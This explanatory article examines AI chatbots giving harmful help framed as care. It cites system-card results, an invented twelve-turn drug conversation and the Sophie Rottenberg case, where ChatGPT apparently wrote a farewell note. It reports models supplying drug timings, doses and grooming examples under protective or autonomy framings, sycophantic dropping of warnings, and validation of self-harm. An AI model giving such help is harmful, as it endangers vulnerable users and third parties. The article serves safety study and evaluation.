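# Harmful Help That AI Models Justify as Considerate in Long Conversations

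## What harmful help for considerate reasons is

Harmful help for considerate reasons occurs when an AI chat model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, gives someone dangerous help and presents it as caring. The model might say that the details will spare the user's family, protect a bystander, respect the user's own choice or make a risky act less dangerous. It may accept this reason from the user or come up with it unprompted. The behaviour can arise in conversations about drugs, self-harm, eating disorders or abuse, where the kind answer is usually, but not always, the safe one.

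### Training, instructions and filters

A chat model starts out as a network that predicts the next word of a text. Nguyen (2026), in *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn*, found that at this stage, the model's preference for harmless tasks over harmful ones is small or near zero. The preference emerges in post-training, when developers turn the network into an assistant by training it on conversations and rewarding the replies they want.

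Part of post-training teaches refusal, which means declining all or part of a request on safety grounds. Developers show the model example replies to dangerous requests. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) compares models trained on examples with a refusal statement and a rationale to models trained on examples with the rationale alone, and reports that the rationale-only models more readily answered harmless questions that look dangerous. Declining such questions is over-refusal. Developers want little over-refusal and little harmful assistance, meaning help that makes serious injury to the user or others easier or more likely.

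Three other things shape what a user finally reads:

- The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that a developer places before the conversation. Consumer apps come with one. A developer who reaches the model directly, through the API, often works without it.
- The reasoning trace is text that many models write to themselves before they answer. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, explains that users see this text at most in summary.
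- A classifier is a separate program that labels messages or conversations by risk, and it can stop a request or a reply.

*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) separates refusals into three layers: an input classifier, the model's own written refusal, and an output filter. It analyses only the written refusal, on the grounds that the other two layers cannot respond to conversational context. If a considerate reason changes an answer, it most plausibly does so in the written refusal layer.

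### How testers score replies

A single-turn test consists of one message and one reply. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, a pre-release test report on one model in two configurations, describes harmful prompts from 16 policy areas in seven languages. The score is the share of replies that did not facilitate the harm. The model scored 94.67% over the API without a system prompt and 99.53% with the system prompt of claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer app. A companion set of benign prompts measures over-refusal, which was 0% over the API and 0.34% on claude.ai. (The model has had a successor since November 2026, which Anthropic presented in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).)

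A multi-turn test covers a whole conversation. Anthropic's policy experts define the persona, aims and tactics of a simulated user, and a second Claude model plays that user. A grader then applies a rubric for the risk area. The conversation passes only if the tested model behaved appropriately throughout.

That rule makes the two kinds of score hard to compare. On suicide and self-harm, Anthropic reports 99.30% for single replies and 60% for conversations, both over the API. Some of a gap like this can arise simply because a conversation contains more replies that could fail. A model that gets each reply right 95% of the time, independently, will complete twelve turns without a lapse in only about 54% of conversations, even though its error rate never changes. Showing drift, a change in safety behaviour as a conversation grows longer, therefore requires separate evidence.

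Grading also goes wrong when it treats only refusals as safe, or treats every reply that opens with a refusal as safe. *HarmMetric Eval* (2025) lists three safe ways to answer a harmful request: refuse it, discourage it, or redirect the person to something better. A crude grader can miss redirection. In *Narration-of-Thought* (2026), an automatic grader sorted replies into refusing, hedging and engaging, and it classed replies that steered people towards support as engaging, although they gave no harmful help. A grader can also make the opposite error and overlook harmful help that follows an opening refusal. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) therefore counts partial compliance separately. Across its tests, models complied fully 17% of the time and partially another 4%.

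### The three conditions

A reply is harmful help for considerate reasons if it gives harmful assistance that the model would have withheld had no one offered a considerate rationale for it. A considerate rationale is a reason that appeals to the good or the rights of someone other than the model.

Whether a reply meets the first condition depends on its effect, however grim the topic or gentle the tone. *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (2026), a study of classifiers that read a model's internal activity, labels its examples by what the reply does to the person it reaches. The dividing line is usually operational detail, meaning specifics that a person could act on rather than general information, but context can move that line. The scoring scale in *Towards Multi-modal Multi-turn Safety* (2026) runs from −3 to 3 and reserves −2 for a reply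 that has no harmful wording but conveys harmful content within the full conversation.

To meet the second condition, care has to serve as a reason for giving the help. A sympathetic tone or a helpline number at the end is not enough. Checking this mostly takes careful reading. The reason may appear in the user's message, the reply or the reasoning trace, though an outsider usually cannot see the trace.

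The third condition is the hardest to show, since it concerns a reply that the model never wrote. If the user supplied the reason, a tester can replace it with a neutral sentence and run the conversation again. The same input can produce a refusal on one run and an answer on the next, so the tester needs many runs of each version. The rest of the wording has to stay the same, because a change in how the user asks could be mistaken for an effect of the reason. In *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026) found across 126,000 conversations that classic persuasion techniques raised compliance.

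If the model supplied the reason itself, a researcher cannot test the reason's effect by deleting it from the input. Something else may have caused the model's decision, which would make the stated reason a rationalisation. A researcher with access to the reasoning trace can remove the reason and let the model continue, or can rule the reason out in the system prompt, but either change may affect more than the reason. A transcript alone can establish the first two conditions but only suggest the third.

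Meeting the third condition alone is no fault. Context is supposed to change answers. OpenAI's rule is that the assistant should refuse once a user indicates illicit intent, even if it would have given the same information in another setting. The Model Spec illustrates this with the volume of a sphere. The assistant may do the calculation for someone who merely mentions a bomb, and must decline for someone who wants to build one. Among the wrong answers is a reply that refuses to help with the bomb and then offers the formula in case the user was only curious about spheres, with the comment "Denies the intent but helps anyway". (That is the text of October 2025. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) describe an update in August 2026 whose main changes concern other matters.)

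### Who supplies the reason

A user can supply a reason through framing, which is the purpose or setting they give for a request. The reason may be true, but the model generally can't check it, and a parent worried about a child can send the same words as a potential abuser. Anthropic found that in some multi-turn child-safety tests, Mythos 5.1 accepted an academic or protective framing and gave operational specifics about how abusers approach children. It added that protective literature already contains that level of detail, and judged that the replies gave abusers no meaningful advantage. That judgment bears on the first condition, because if it is right, these replies resembled the behaviour but did little harm.

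When the model supplies the reason, the user need not have argued for anything. Anthropic's clearest example comes from the single-turn tests, where Fable 5.1 scored almost two percentage points below the earlier Claude Opus 5 over the API. Most of the gap came from questions about illegal drugs. The model tended to refuse the explicit request but then give related operational detail in a reply framed as reducing harm. In one scenario it declined to name a dose for an injection but described specifics of injecting more safely. Many of these replies discouraged drug use, and Anthropic describes its grading as deliberately conservative, so a public-health worker might well find some of them acceptable.

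Other Claude models show related weaknesses. Anthropic wrote that Opus 5's replies are longer and more detailed than is desirable in some harm-reduction contexts. Claude Opus 5.5 scored slightly lower than Opus 5 on single-turn tests, again mainly on illegal drugs, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). None of these results meets the third condition by itself, because they show detail and a caring frame together but include no comparison run without the frame.

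The distinction matters for prevention because training a model to be warier of users' claims does nothing about justifications the model writes for itself. The two kinds of justification also blend in long conversations. For example, a user mentions a worried sister early on, and many turns later the model cites her as its own reason for answering.

### Four behaviours that look similar

A sycophantic model tells users that their plan is sound because they seem to want to hear it, whereas a model that helps for considerate reasons may argue against the plan at length and still provide the details. The two can occur together, but validation without practical help is closer to sycophancy. For example, Anthropic noticed that Mythos 5.1 sometimes implicitly validated self-harm as a way of coping while discouraging it in the same reply. That is undesirable, but validation alone gives the user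 no operational detail.

When a model justifies harmful help as considerate, it accepts that the help is real and claims that it does good. This differs from complying with fiction or role-play, where the justification is that the help isn't real because it is part of a story. Anthropic describes a request for a novel scene involving a deceptive phone call about polling places. The model wrote the scene but left out the script of the call, explaining that the script would work just as well outside the book.

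A model may also give harmful help because it fails to notice the risk, in which case it needs no reason to set a concern aside. According to Axios' *Study* (2026), the nonprofit Transluce simulated more than 50,000 multi-turn conversations and found most models too willing to help with farewell notes and similar tasks when the user's distress should have been apparent. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) covers a test by the company Mpathic, in which 50 clinicians designed 300 role plays about suicide, each ten to fifteen turns long. Leading chatbots mostly avoided dangerous answers to direct prompts but struggled when the signs were subtle or spread over a long conversation. A reply that misses the risk can sound as supportive as one given for a considerate reason, so an observer may be unable to tell them apart without the reasoning trace.

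Legitimate safety advice is the hardest thing to distinguish from harmful help for considerate reasons, because the reason offered for it is considerate and also good. OpenAI's Model Spec counts it as a failure when an assistant asked about knife technique only recommends professional guidance. A model should tell anyone what to do when someone collapses, with or without a touching reason, so this advice doesn't meet the third condition and normally doesn't meet the first either. People disagree about specific advice on doing a dangerous thing less dangerously. Supporters of harm reduction, a public-health approach that does not require people to stop, defend such advice.

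### One conversation, twelve turns

The following invented conversation leaves out the drugs, the amounts and all other specifics. A user at a party asks a chat app how much of one drug they can take on top of another. The model declines to give an amount, warns that the combination can be dangerous, describes signs of an emergency in general terms and urges the user to call for medical help if those signs appear. This reply contains no harmful assistance, so it doesn't meet the first condition and the other two need not be checked. The same is true of replies 2 to 4. The user asks what to do if somebody passes out and whether to wait before calling an ambulance, then chats about the music, and the model answers as it would answer anyone.

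At turn 5, the user mentions a friend who will copy whatever the user does. At turn 6, the user adds that they are an adult and have made up their mind. The model expresses concern for the friend and agrees that the decision is the user's, but still withholds the amount. Replies 5 and 6 therefore contain considerate reasons but no harmful help for those reasons to justify.

At turn 7 the user complains about being lectured, and the model apologises and drops its warnings. This is sycophancy, but the reply contains no operational detail. At turn 8 the user mentions in passing that they take a prescription medicine every day, and the model misses the risk and continues without taking it into account. Neither reply meets the first condition.

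Reply 9 is different. When the user asks how to pace the evening, the model repeats that it cannot recommend mixing the drugs, but then gives timings for this particular pair, saying this is safer. A strict grader would find the first condition met. The second is also met because the model gave that reason. Whether the third is met remains open. Replies 10 and 11 clarify the timings with the same justification and get the same verdict.

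At turn 12 the user repeats the opening question word for word, and this time the model gives an amount. Its stated reason is that the user is going ahead anyway and the friend will follow, so an accurate figure is safer than a guess. The first two conditions are clearly met. The reason came partly from the user, who brought up the friend and the settled decision, and partly from the model, which built the argument from those details.

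At turn 1 the question came from a stranger, and it was easy to decide to refuse and give some safety information. By turn 12 the person repeating the question has a plan, a companion and a history of getting answers, so another refusal may look like abandoning them. But the new facts are hardly reasons to answer, because a second person is now at risk and the daily medicine makes any general figure less reliable. A single-turn test would have covered only the first reply, and the model would have passed.

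The refusal at turn 1 can't serve as the comparison that the third condition calls for, because too much else changed in between. A tester would keep the conversation as it stands, replace the remarks about the friend and the decision with remarks about the music, adjust the replies that mention them, and run each version a hundred times. Suppose the model gives an amount in 40 runs of the original. If it does so in only 5 runs of the altered version, the user's reasons strongly influenced it. If it still does so in 38, something else led it to give the amount, perhaps the timings already given at turn 9, and the talk of the friend was mostly rationalisation. The tester would still have to read those 38 replies, since in some of them the model may have thought of a considerate reason of its own.

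## Protecting other people as a reason to help

A considerate rationale often concerns someone outside the conversation, such as a parent who will grieve, a child who may meet an abuser or a friend who is ill. The argument for helping on that person's account has three premises:

1. A third party stands to be hurt.
2. The help would lessen that hurt.
3. Giving the help does not make the harmful act more likely.

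If all three are true, refusing leaves the danger unchanged and the third party worse off, so the model should help. Many ordinary requests fit this pattern. For example, if a grandparent asks how to lock away medicines before a toddler visits, the model should answer without worrying about what the answer might encourage.

### What the argument takes for granted

A model usually has only the user's word that the third party exists. Even when the danger to that person is real, it may come from the act the user wants help with. Preventing the act would then protect the third party far better than softening its effects.

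Whether help would lessen the hurt depends on what the help is compared with. The natural comparison, between the act with the help and the act without it, assumes the act will happen and leaves out everything else the model could do for the third party. If another reply would protect that person as well or better, at less risk, the model should give that reply, even if all three premises are true.

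This reasoning assumes that helping doesn't make the act more likely. Users rarely state that assumption, so it is easy to overlook, but when the benefit is modest it has to be almost exactly true. Suppose that a person's probability of suicide is p without a farewell note and q with one, and that the note would reduce the family's suffering by a fraction r. If we count only the family's suffering, the note does more good than harm when q × (1 − r) is less than p. If the note reduces the suffering by a tenth, a rise in the probability from 9% to 10% cancels the benefit. If the person's own death counts for as much as the family's suffering, a rise to about 9.5% is enough. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones, but a small comfort to the family can't make up for much extra risk of death.

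### Sophie Rottenberg's farewell note

Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old American who had worked as a public health policy analyst, died by suicide in February 2025. In July her family learned that she had confided in ChatGPT for months. She had set it up as a therapist called Harry, using a prompt shared on Reddit. Her mother, the journalist Laura Reiley, described the conversations in *What My Daughter Told ChatGPT Before She Took Her Life* (The New York Times, 2025). Reiley later gave the nearly 1,800-page log to the US broadcaster NPR.

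Around early November 2024, Sophie told the chatbot that she planned to end her life but did not want to, because of what it would do to her family. The chatbot urged her to reach out to someone right away. WKBW, a local television station, reported in 2025 that her prompt had told the chatbot not to refer her to professionals. At other times it still recommended professional help, a safety plan and the 988 crisis line. In December she told her parents that she was suicidal, but she presented the crisis as passing, and her first concern was to reassure them.

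Reiley says Sophie asked the chatbot to improve her farewell note and to help her find something that would minimise her parents' pain. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) adds that the chatbot refused twice and wrote the note on the third request. The accounts differ on how much of the text came from ChatGPT, since Reiley's essay describes editing and NPR describes writing. Reiley thought the note did not sound like her daughter.

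OpenAI told NPR that the situation was heartbreaking and that the company had continued to strengthen ChatGPT's responses in difficult moments with input from mental health experts. Sophie's parents chose not to sue. *She turned to ChatGPT during a mental health crisis* (Chatterjee, 2026) reports that Reiley, Sophie's mother, does not believe ChatGPT caused the death, but believes that without it, the people around Sophie would have seen more of her distress and she might still be alive.

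The first premise of the third-party argument was true here, since her parents stood to be hurt about as badly as anyone can be. But Reiley wrote in The New York Times that the note did not lessen their hurt and that no letter, however well written, could have. Other bereaved families may treasure a note, and Reiley's testimony speaks only for her own family, but that was the family this note was supposed to help.

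It is harder to say whether the note made the death more likely. A farewell note contains no practical information about how to die. Helping to write one would be harmful if it weakened the person's reasons for staying alive, and the logs are not enough to determine whether it did.

It is also unclear whether Sophie's wish to spare her parents is why the chatbot helped her. The chatbot refused twice before complying, which could also be explained by her persistence or by ordinary variation between runs of a model. Neither the essay nor NPR's report gives the wording of the three requests.

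The chatbot could have served the parents' interests far better by helping Sophie write them a letter about how bad things had become, which they could read while she was alive. That would have used the same writing skills as making her goodbye gentler. NPR showed the log to Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist who runs a suicide-prevention nonprofit. She said that the chatbot responded to Sophie's request and not necessarily to her state of mind. She also thought that it missed the chance to help Sophie find a way to tell her therapist or parents about her struggles.

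### How concern for a family can hold someone back

In November, Sophie said the harm to her family was her reason for not wanting to die. A note meant to make that harm bearable could weaken this reason, because it may seem to let a person end their own pain and still protect the people they love. Two lines of research on suicide are relevant to whether this happens.

The psychologist Thomas Joiner proposed the interpersonal theory of suicide in 2005. *First- and Second-Generation Psychological Theories of Suicidal Behaviour* (2024) summarises it. In this theory, the desire for suicide comes from feeling both that one does not belong and that one is a burden. It holds that this desire leads to a fatal attempt only if the person has also become able to act on it, which happens through repeated exposure to painful or frightening experiences.

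Perceived burdensomeness is especially relevant to suicide notes. *How Is the Presence of Company Related to Thwarted Belongingness* (2020) defines it as seeing oneself as a burden and concluding that one's death would relieve others. Someone who believes this sees their death as considerate. A chatbot that helps make the death easier on the family leaves the belief unchallenged and may seem to agree with it.

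Sophie's words in November suggested that she did not think her family would be better off without her, since she expected her death to devastate them. Reiley and Whiteside both describe her as ashamed, which is not the same as feeling like a burden. But a person may hold both expectations, thinking that their family will suffer terribly for a while and then be better off. To someone in that state of mind, shortening the suffering seems like the last problem left to solve, and a well-written note looks like a way to do it.

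The other line of research is about what keeps people alive. The psychologist Marsha Linehan and her colleagues developed the Reasons for Living Inventory, a questionnaire that *Suicide Protective Factors Among Trans Adults* (2013) describes in detail. Respondents rate the importance of 48 possible reasons for not killing themselves on a scale from 1 to 6. The items form six groups: beliefs about surviving and coping, responsibility to family, concerns about one's children, fear of suicide, fear of social disapproval and moral objections. The family and children groups are about people who would be left behind.

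*Self-rated functioning in family, social, and social-life domains* (2026) describes such reasons as beliefs, responsibilities and commitments that may discourage suicidal behaviour despite distress. Help that weakens one of them could therefore do harm even if the person's mood stayed the same or briefly improved.

### How strong this research is

Perceived burdensomeness is the better-supported half of Joiner's account of suicidal desire. *Perceived burdensomeness and suicidal ideation* (2026) reports that it had a stronger and more stable association with suicidal thoughts in earlier research than the feeling of not belonging did. *Mapping interpersonal-to-cognitive pathways with suicidal ideation* (2026) likewise describes the findings on belonging as mixed and generally weaker. When *Childhood trauma and suicidal behavior risk* (2026) examined both feelings together, only burdensomeness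 was independently associated with the risk of suicidal behaviour. But that study measured everything at one time, so it can't show whether feeling like a burden raises the risk or whether something else produces both.

The evidence is less consistent among adolescents. *Why do adolescents attempt suicide?* (2024), a systematic review, found support for the full theory mainly among young people already at risk, while in several other studies only burdensomeness was associated with more severe suicidal thoughts. Suicidal thoughts decreased after young people in hospital received a treatment aimed specifically at burdensomeness, which comes closer to showing that burdensomeness is a cause. But their sense of belonging also improved, so it is hard to say which change mattered.

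Research on reasons for living has similar limits. *The Pet-Specific Reasons for Living Scale* (2026) notes that people who score higher on Linehan's inventory consistently have fewer suicidal thoughts and attempts. In *Reasons for living and depressive symptomatology in young adults* (2025), those who had attempted suicide scored lower than those who had not. But depression or a past attempt could lower a person's score, so the low scores may not have come first.

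The evidence on family is weaker than the evidence on reasons for living in general. In *Toward integrating clinical and non-clinical associates of suicidality* (2026), a study of young people in Nairobi, responsibility toward family or living with family was the most common protective factor, reported by 61.5%, but that doesn't show how much it protected them. *Reasons for living and hope as the protective factors against suicidality* (2016) found that Chinese patients with depression who had a stronger sense of responsibility to family tended to have fewer suicidal thoughts, but it singles out hope and beliefs about coping as the significant effects.

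None of these studies looked at farewell notes, so the idea that easing a family's pain removes a restraint is an inference from them, though a reasonable one. An experiment that helped suicidal people with their notes would be unethical, so better evidence would probably have to come from real conversations, which are hard to get. Giacomazzo, in *Sam Altman Blasted by Grieving Mother Over ChatGPT's Role* (2026), reports that Reiley has criticised OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, for refusing to share dead users' chats with researchers unless those users had consented. Altman defends the refusal on privacy grounds. He has also said that experts aren't sure what to do about suicide and chatbots, and Reiley replied that researchers have been asking for this data.

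This uncertainty counts against writing the note. The third-party argument works only if the help does not raise the risk, and the research gives some reason to think it might. A refusal may also do harm by making the person feel rejected by the one listener they have confided in, which is a good reason to keep talking but not much of a reason to write the note. The research also suggests caution about replies that use the family as a threat. If a chatbot tells a person who is already ashamed that they will ruin their parents' lives, they may feel more like a burden. Whiteside told NPR that she would talk about the suicidal thoughts first, asking what they had been like that day and what had happened just before they came.

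### Questions about protecting a child

In Sophie's case, the user's own act threatened the third party. In most protective requests, the user says that someone else is the danger. For example, a parent asks how to recognise grooming, in which an abuser wins a child's trust in order to exploit the child. The first two premises are easy to accept here, since children do face this danger and adults who recognise it early can step in. Whether an answer makes abuse more likely depends on who else sends the same question.

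Before releasing Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, Anthropic tested it with a user request for the warning signs of grooming. The model recognised that the information could be misused, but this only affected the framing of its reply, to which it added warnings and caveats. The reply gave more operational detail than that of an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, and included examples of the language used in different grooming tactics.

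A caveat that the information could be misused does little in this situation, because a sincere parent doesn't need it and an abuser will ignore it. If the risk of misuse is a reason for caution, it should affect how much detail the model gives. Anthropic saw something similar in a test about elections, where Mythos 5 acknowledged in its reasoning that some voter outreach scripts could be deceptive but wrote them anyway.

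Mythos 5 did not accept every protective purpose. It refused to explain terms connected with child sexual abuse even when the user had a plausible legitimate reason to ask, and it gave no harmful replies in Anthropic's single-turn child-safety tests, which use clearly harmful requests. The weakness appeared when a request had a believable protective purpose and the right amount of detail was a matter of judgment.

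The same difficulty came up in September with the successor, Claude Mythos 5.1, in the multi-turn tests where that model accepted a protective framing. Anthropic reports that it still recognised risk in conversations framed this way. Over the API, it behaved appropriately throughout 84% of the multi-turn child-safety conversations, against 89% for Mythos 5. The margins of error overlap, and the scores cover many kinds of scenario, so they don't show that protective framing had become more effective. Reviewers did find Mythos 5.1 somewhat more susceptible than Mythos 5 to framings that could legitimise a harmful request, though the clearest example they gave was academic and concerned violent extremism. (The system prompt of the consumer app largely resolved the child-safety problem in both models.)

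Anthropic argues in defence of those replies that protective literature already contains the same level of detail. This is a serious point, because the replies should be judged by how much easier they make abuse than it would be without the model. Books and guides for parents and teachers describe these tactics because adults need the descriptions to recognise them. If an abuser can read the same material in a library, refusing to provide it mostly makes things harder for parents.

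But available information can still be harmful. A guide for parents answers the questions its writers chose, whereas a chatbot answers follow-up questions and can tailor its answers to a particular child or situation. That is more worrying in a multi-turn conversation, where these lapses occurred. Anthropic also reports no measurement to support its judgment, such as a comparison of the replies with published guides. In June, it took a stricter view of a different case. It objected to Mythos 5 volunteering background on weapons, even though the material was easy to find elsewhere, because the model had shared it before it could judge whether that was appropriate.

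### What sincere users need

Most people who ask about the warning signs of grooming are almost certainly worried adults. Refusing to answer would fail all of them and only inconvenience a few abusers, who have other sources. It might also teach parents not to ask. Vague advice such as "watch for changes in behaviour" is of little use to a parent who has just found a strange message on a child's phone and needs to know whether it is innocent. Examples of what abusers write may be the most useful part of the reply for that parent, but they are also what Anthropic's reviewers criticised.

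Even if 999 of every 1,000 people who ask are sincere, a model still has to decide how much detail to give, because it has options between refusing and telling everything. It should compare what the extra detail adds for those 999, beyond a good general answer, with what it adds for the remaining one. A parent gains a lot from learning how to recognise a pattern, how to raise it with the child without causing alarm, and where to report it, while an abuser gains very little. An account of how to carry out a tactic successfully helps a parent much less, and it is the part an abuser would want. A model can often serve the sincere user fully by presenting the same facts from the position of someone watching over the child.

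This doesn't always work. Some details are useful for both purposes, and a child-protection worker may need details that a general answer leaves out. A model that can't verify the user's job will sometimes disappoint such people. But there is little sign that being careful about detail has to make a model refuse ordinary questions. In Anthropic's June tests, Mythos 5 refused none of the benign single-turn requests about child safety, so it had some room to give less detail without turning parents away.

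### Keeping a friend with bulimia safe

In another request from the June tests, someone who wanted to keep a friend with bulimia safe asked for guidance on electrolytes, the salts that repeated purging can deplete. According to Anthropic, Mythos Preview gave instructions and Mythos 5 declined. Mythos 5 therefore gave more information than its predecessor about grooming but less about bulimia, so the change between the models was not a general increase or decrease in trust towards people who say they are protecting someone.

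The friend has a strong case. Bulimia can be medically dangerous, many people with it hide it or refuse treatment, and a housemate may be the only person who knows. A refusal can sound to that housemate like advice to do nothing.

However, the ill person's own behaviour is the source of the danger, and instructions for managing one of its effects could make it seem safe to continue. The user may pass the advice on for that purpose, with the best intentions. The ill friend may also be the user, since people sometimes find it easier to ask about themselves this way. Neither the user nor the model knows the results of the blood tests that a doctor would want before advising on electrolytes. So even if the user is honest, the help might not reduce the harm and might make the harmful behaviour more likely.

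None of this justifies leaving the friend without help. The model can explain which symptoms need emergency care, how to bring up the subject without blame and how to find treatment, and it can encourage the friend to involve someone who can examine the ill person. Some friends will still want more than this, and a few could use it well. Anthropic counts the refusal as an improvement but does not describe what Mythos 5 offered instead, which would determine how good the reply was for a sincere friend.

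## Respecting the user's autonomy as a reason to help

The person in the bulimia example asked on a friend's behalf. Other users ask for dangerous help for themselves and argue that the decision is their own. A model that accepts this argument may say that it respects their choice and then help. This rationale holds only if the choice mainly concerns the person making it, that person is competent and informed, and respecting the choice means helping with it as well as not interfering.

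Many requests meet all three conditions. A kidney patient who has decided to stop dialysis may want help explaining the decision to a doctor or a daughter, or a list of questions about palliative care. A model should give that help, even though the decision will shorten the patient's life. The argument from autonomy is harder to defend when someone in a crisis asks for a means of self-injury.

### Mill, Feinberg and medical ethics

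The classic starting point for this argument is *On Liberty* (1859), in which John Stuart Mill argued that society may force an adult to do something only to prevent harm to others. A person's own good is a reason to argue or plead with them, but not to compel them. Mill excluded children from this principle and made an exception for adults who are in no position to choose. In his example, a bystander who sees a man about to step onto an unsafe bridge may seize him if there is no time for a warning, because the man doesn't want to fall into the river. If the danger is only a possibility, the bystander should warn him and let him decide, unless he is delirious or too agitated or absorbed to reflect.

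In *Harm to Self* (1986), the American philosopher Joel Feinberg developed that allowance into a distinction between hard and soft paternalism. Hard paternalism overrides a competent adult's voluntary choice for that adult's own good. Soft paternalism intervenes only when the choice is not substantially voluntary, or for long enough to find out whether it is. Feinberg accepted only soft paternalism. He also thought that the more dangerous and irreversible an act is, the more voluntary the choice should have to be before others let the person go ahead.

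The standard account of respect for autonomy in medicine is Tom Beauchamp and James Childress's *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, first published in 1979. It lists respect for autonomy as one of four principles, alongside avoiding harm, doing good and justice, and none of the four automatically outranks the others. In this account, a person chooses autonomously when they act intentionally, with understanding and without controlling influences. Beauchamp and Childress also expect professionals to actively support autonomy by disclosing information and helping patients reach a decision.

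None of these writers thought a stated wish was decisive by itself. Mill and Feinberg allowed intervention in some cases, and someone who tells a chatbot at night that they have made up their mind may be such a case.

### Competence in a crisis

Psychiatrists usually assess decision-making capacity by four abilities, which Paul Appelbaum and Thomas Grisso set out in 1988. The patient has to express a choice, understand the relevant information, appreciate that it applies to them, and reason with it. The standard is not especially high, and the law often presumes that adults meet it. Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005 in England and Wales, an unwise decision does not by itself show that someone lacks capacity.

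Depression doesn't always take away the capacity to make decisions. The MacArthur Treatment Competence Study (Grisso and Appelbaum, 1995) found that about three-quarters of patients hospitalized with depression performed adequately on every measure. A model that treated all depressed adults as incompetent would be wrong about most of them. But the patients were deciding about treatment, not about death, and such tests probably detect confusion better than hopelessness. Someone can understand every fact about their illness and still be unable to believe that they might feel different in a month. In a 1997 discussion of consent to medical research, the philosopher Carl Elliott argued that severely depressed people may know about a risk and not care what happens to them.

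The speed with which suicidal thoughts can arise and change is a bigger problem for the claim of competence. Eberhard Deisenhammer and colleagues (2009) interviewed 82 patients after a suicide attempt, and nearly half said that ten minutes or less had passed between the first thought of suicide in that episode and the attempt. Thomas Simon and colleagues (2001) found that about a quarter of people aged 13 to 34 who had survived a nearly fatal attempt had acted less than five minutes after deciding to. Even in people who think about suicide for months, the desire for it varies. When Evan Kleiman and colleagues (2017) asked participants about their suicidal thoughts several times a day, nearly all reported sharp changes in intensity within a few hours.

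People who survive such a crisis often do not go on to die by suicide. In 1978 Richard Seiden published a follow-up of 515 people who had been stopped during a suicide attempt, some of them decades earlier. About 94% were still alive or had died of natural causes.

These studies rely on survivors, who may misremember how long they deliberated and may have planned for less time than people who die. Deisenhammer's team found stronger intent among those whose attempts had taken longer to develop. The shortest intervals also don't fit Sophie Rottenberg, who talked to ChatGPT about suicide for months. But a long conversation isn't clear evidence of a settled decision, because the person could equally be going back and forth.

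Soft paternalism suits this uncertainty because a refusal only delays someone whose wish is settled, while help given that night may take decades from the life of someone whose wish would have passed by morning. A model also has no good way to tell a settled wish from a passing one. It can ask, but it can't examine anyone, and it usually can't tell whether the user has been drinking, is under 18 or has someone beside them telling them what to type.

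Whether the person is informed is the part of the claim that a model can change. A person who believes that nothing will help may never have heard of a treatment that could, or may have a false idea of what happens when someone calls a crisis line. Giving them accurate information respects their autonomy and is safe.

### Being left alone and being helped

Even if the user is competent, informed and settled, it doesn't follow that anyone has to help. A right to be left alone requires other people not to interfere, which is different from a claim to their assistance. Declining to answer a question is not interference in Mill's sense, because the user remains free to act.

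The law in several countries distinguishes between allowing a person's choice and helping to carry it out. The Suicide Act 1961 decriminalized suicide in England and Wales, but assisting it remained a crime. In *Washington v. Glucksberg* (1997), the US Supreme Court found no constitutional right to assistance with suicide, although American patients may refuse treatment that keeps them alive. Of these examples, the European Court of Human Rights' ruling in *Haas v. Switzerland* (2011), a case brought by a man with bipolar disorder, gives the most support to a user who appeals to autonomy. The court accepted that deciding how and when to die can be part of a person's private life, provided the person can decide freely, but not that the state had to help him obtain a lethal drug without a prescription.

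Laws can be wrong, and respecting autonomy includes a duty to help people make informed decisions, so the law alone may not settle the question. A doctor who never explained a patient's options would not be respecting that patient merely by not interfering. But this duty covers only what helps someone decide, such as what a condition is likely to do, which treatments exist, what the law allows and what a choice would mean for the person and those around them. Instructions for self-injury add almost nothing to anyone's understanding of whether to live, because they concern how to carry out a decision already made.

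Mill thought that if people may do something, others should generally be free to advise them to do it. He was less sure when the adviser profits from the advice. Although a chatbot company has no interest in a user's death, it may benefit from keeping the user talking, and agreeing with the user is an easy way to do that. Adam Raine's parents make an allegation of this kind against OpenAI in their lawsuit, discussed below.

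### Assisted dying as the hard case

Lawful assisted dying, which Oregon has allowed since 1997, seems to show that respect can sometimes require help. Where it is legal, doctors give eligible, competent adults the means to end their lives, and supporters of these laws see this as respecting autonomy, not as a failure of care. If a doctor may do this, an outright ban on a model doing the same needs a better defence than "suicide is bad".

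The steps Oregon requires before a prescription are part of the defence. Two doctors must confirm that the patient is terminally ill, is expected to live six months or less, and is capable of making the decision. They must also explain alternatives such as hospice care. The patient must ask more than once, normally with a waiting period between requests, and sign a written request in front of witnesses. If either doctor suspects that a psychological disorder is impairing the patient's judgment, the patient must see a mental health professional before the process continues. The doctors also report their actions to the state.

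Each step tests an assumption behind the autonomy argument. The examination and second opinion test whether the patient is right about their illness. Repeated requests test whether the wish lasts, and the witnesses offer some protection against pressure from relatives. A user can describe all of this in a chat, but the model would have only that user's word for it. Asking "are you sure?" three times in an evening also wouldn't show whether the wish lasts, as a waiting period would.

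Even these laws don't entitle patients to a particular doctor's help, since Oregon lets doctors decline to take part. Roughly a third of the people who receive a prescription there never use it. Some die of their illness first, and others seem to want the option more than they want to use it, which is another reason not to treat a request for the means to die as a final decision.

The Netherlands makes the argument harder because its law on assisted dying requires unbearable suffering with no prospect of improvement, not a terminal illness. Doctors there sometimes accept requests based on psychiatric suffering, so we can't assume that wanting to die because of a mental illness always shows incapacity. But they must consult an independent colleague, and in psychiatric cases they are expected to involve an independent psychiatrist. A system that allows assisted dying on broader grounds depends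 more on someone who can get to know the patient.

A model can still help a person considering assisted dying by explaining where it is lawful, who qualifies, how to raise the subject with a doctor and what palliative care offers. Refusing to discuss the law with a dying adult would be paternalistic and hard to defend.

### Adam Raine and Zane Shamblin

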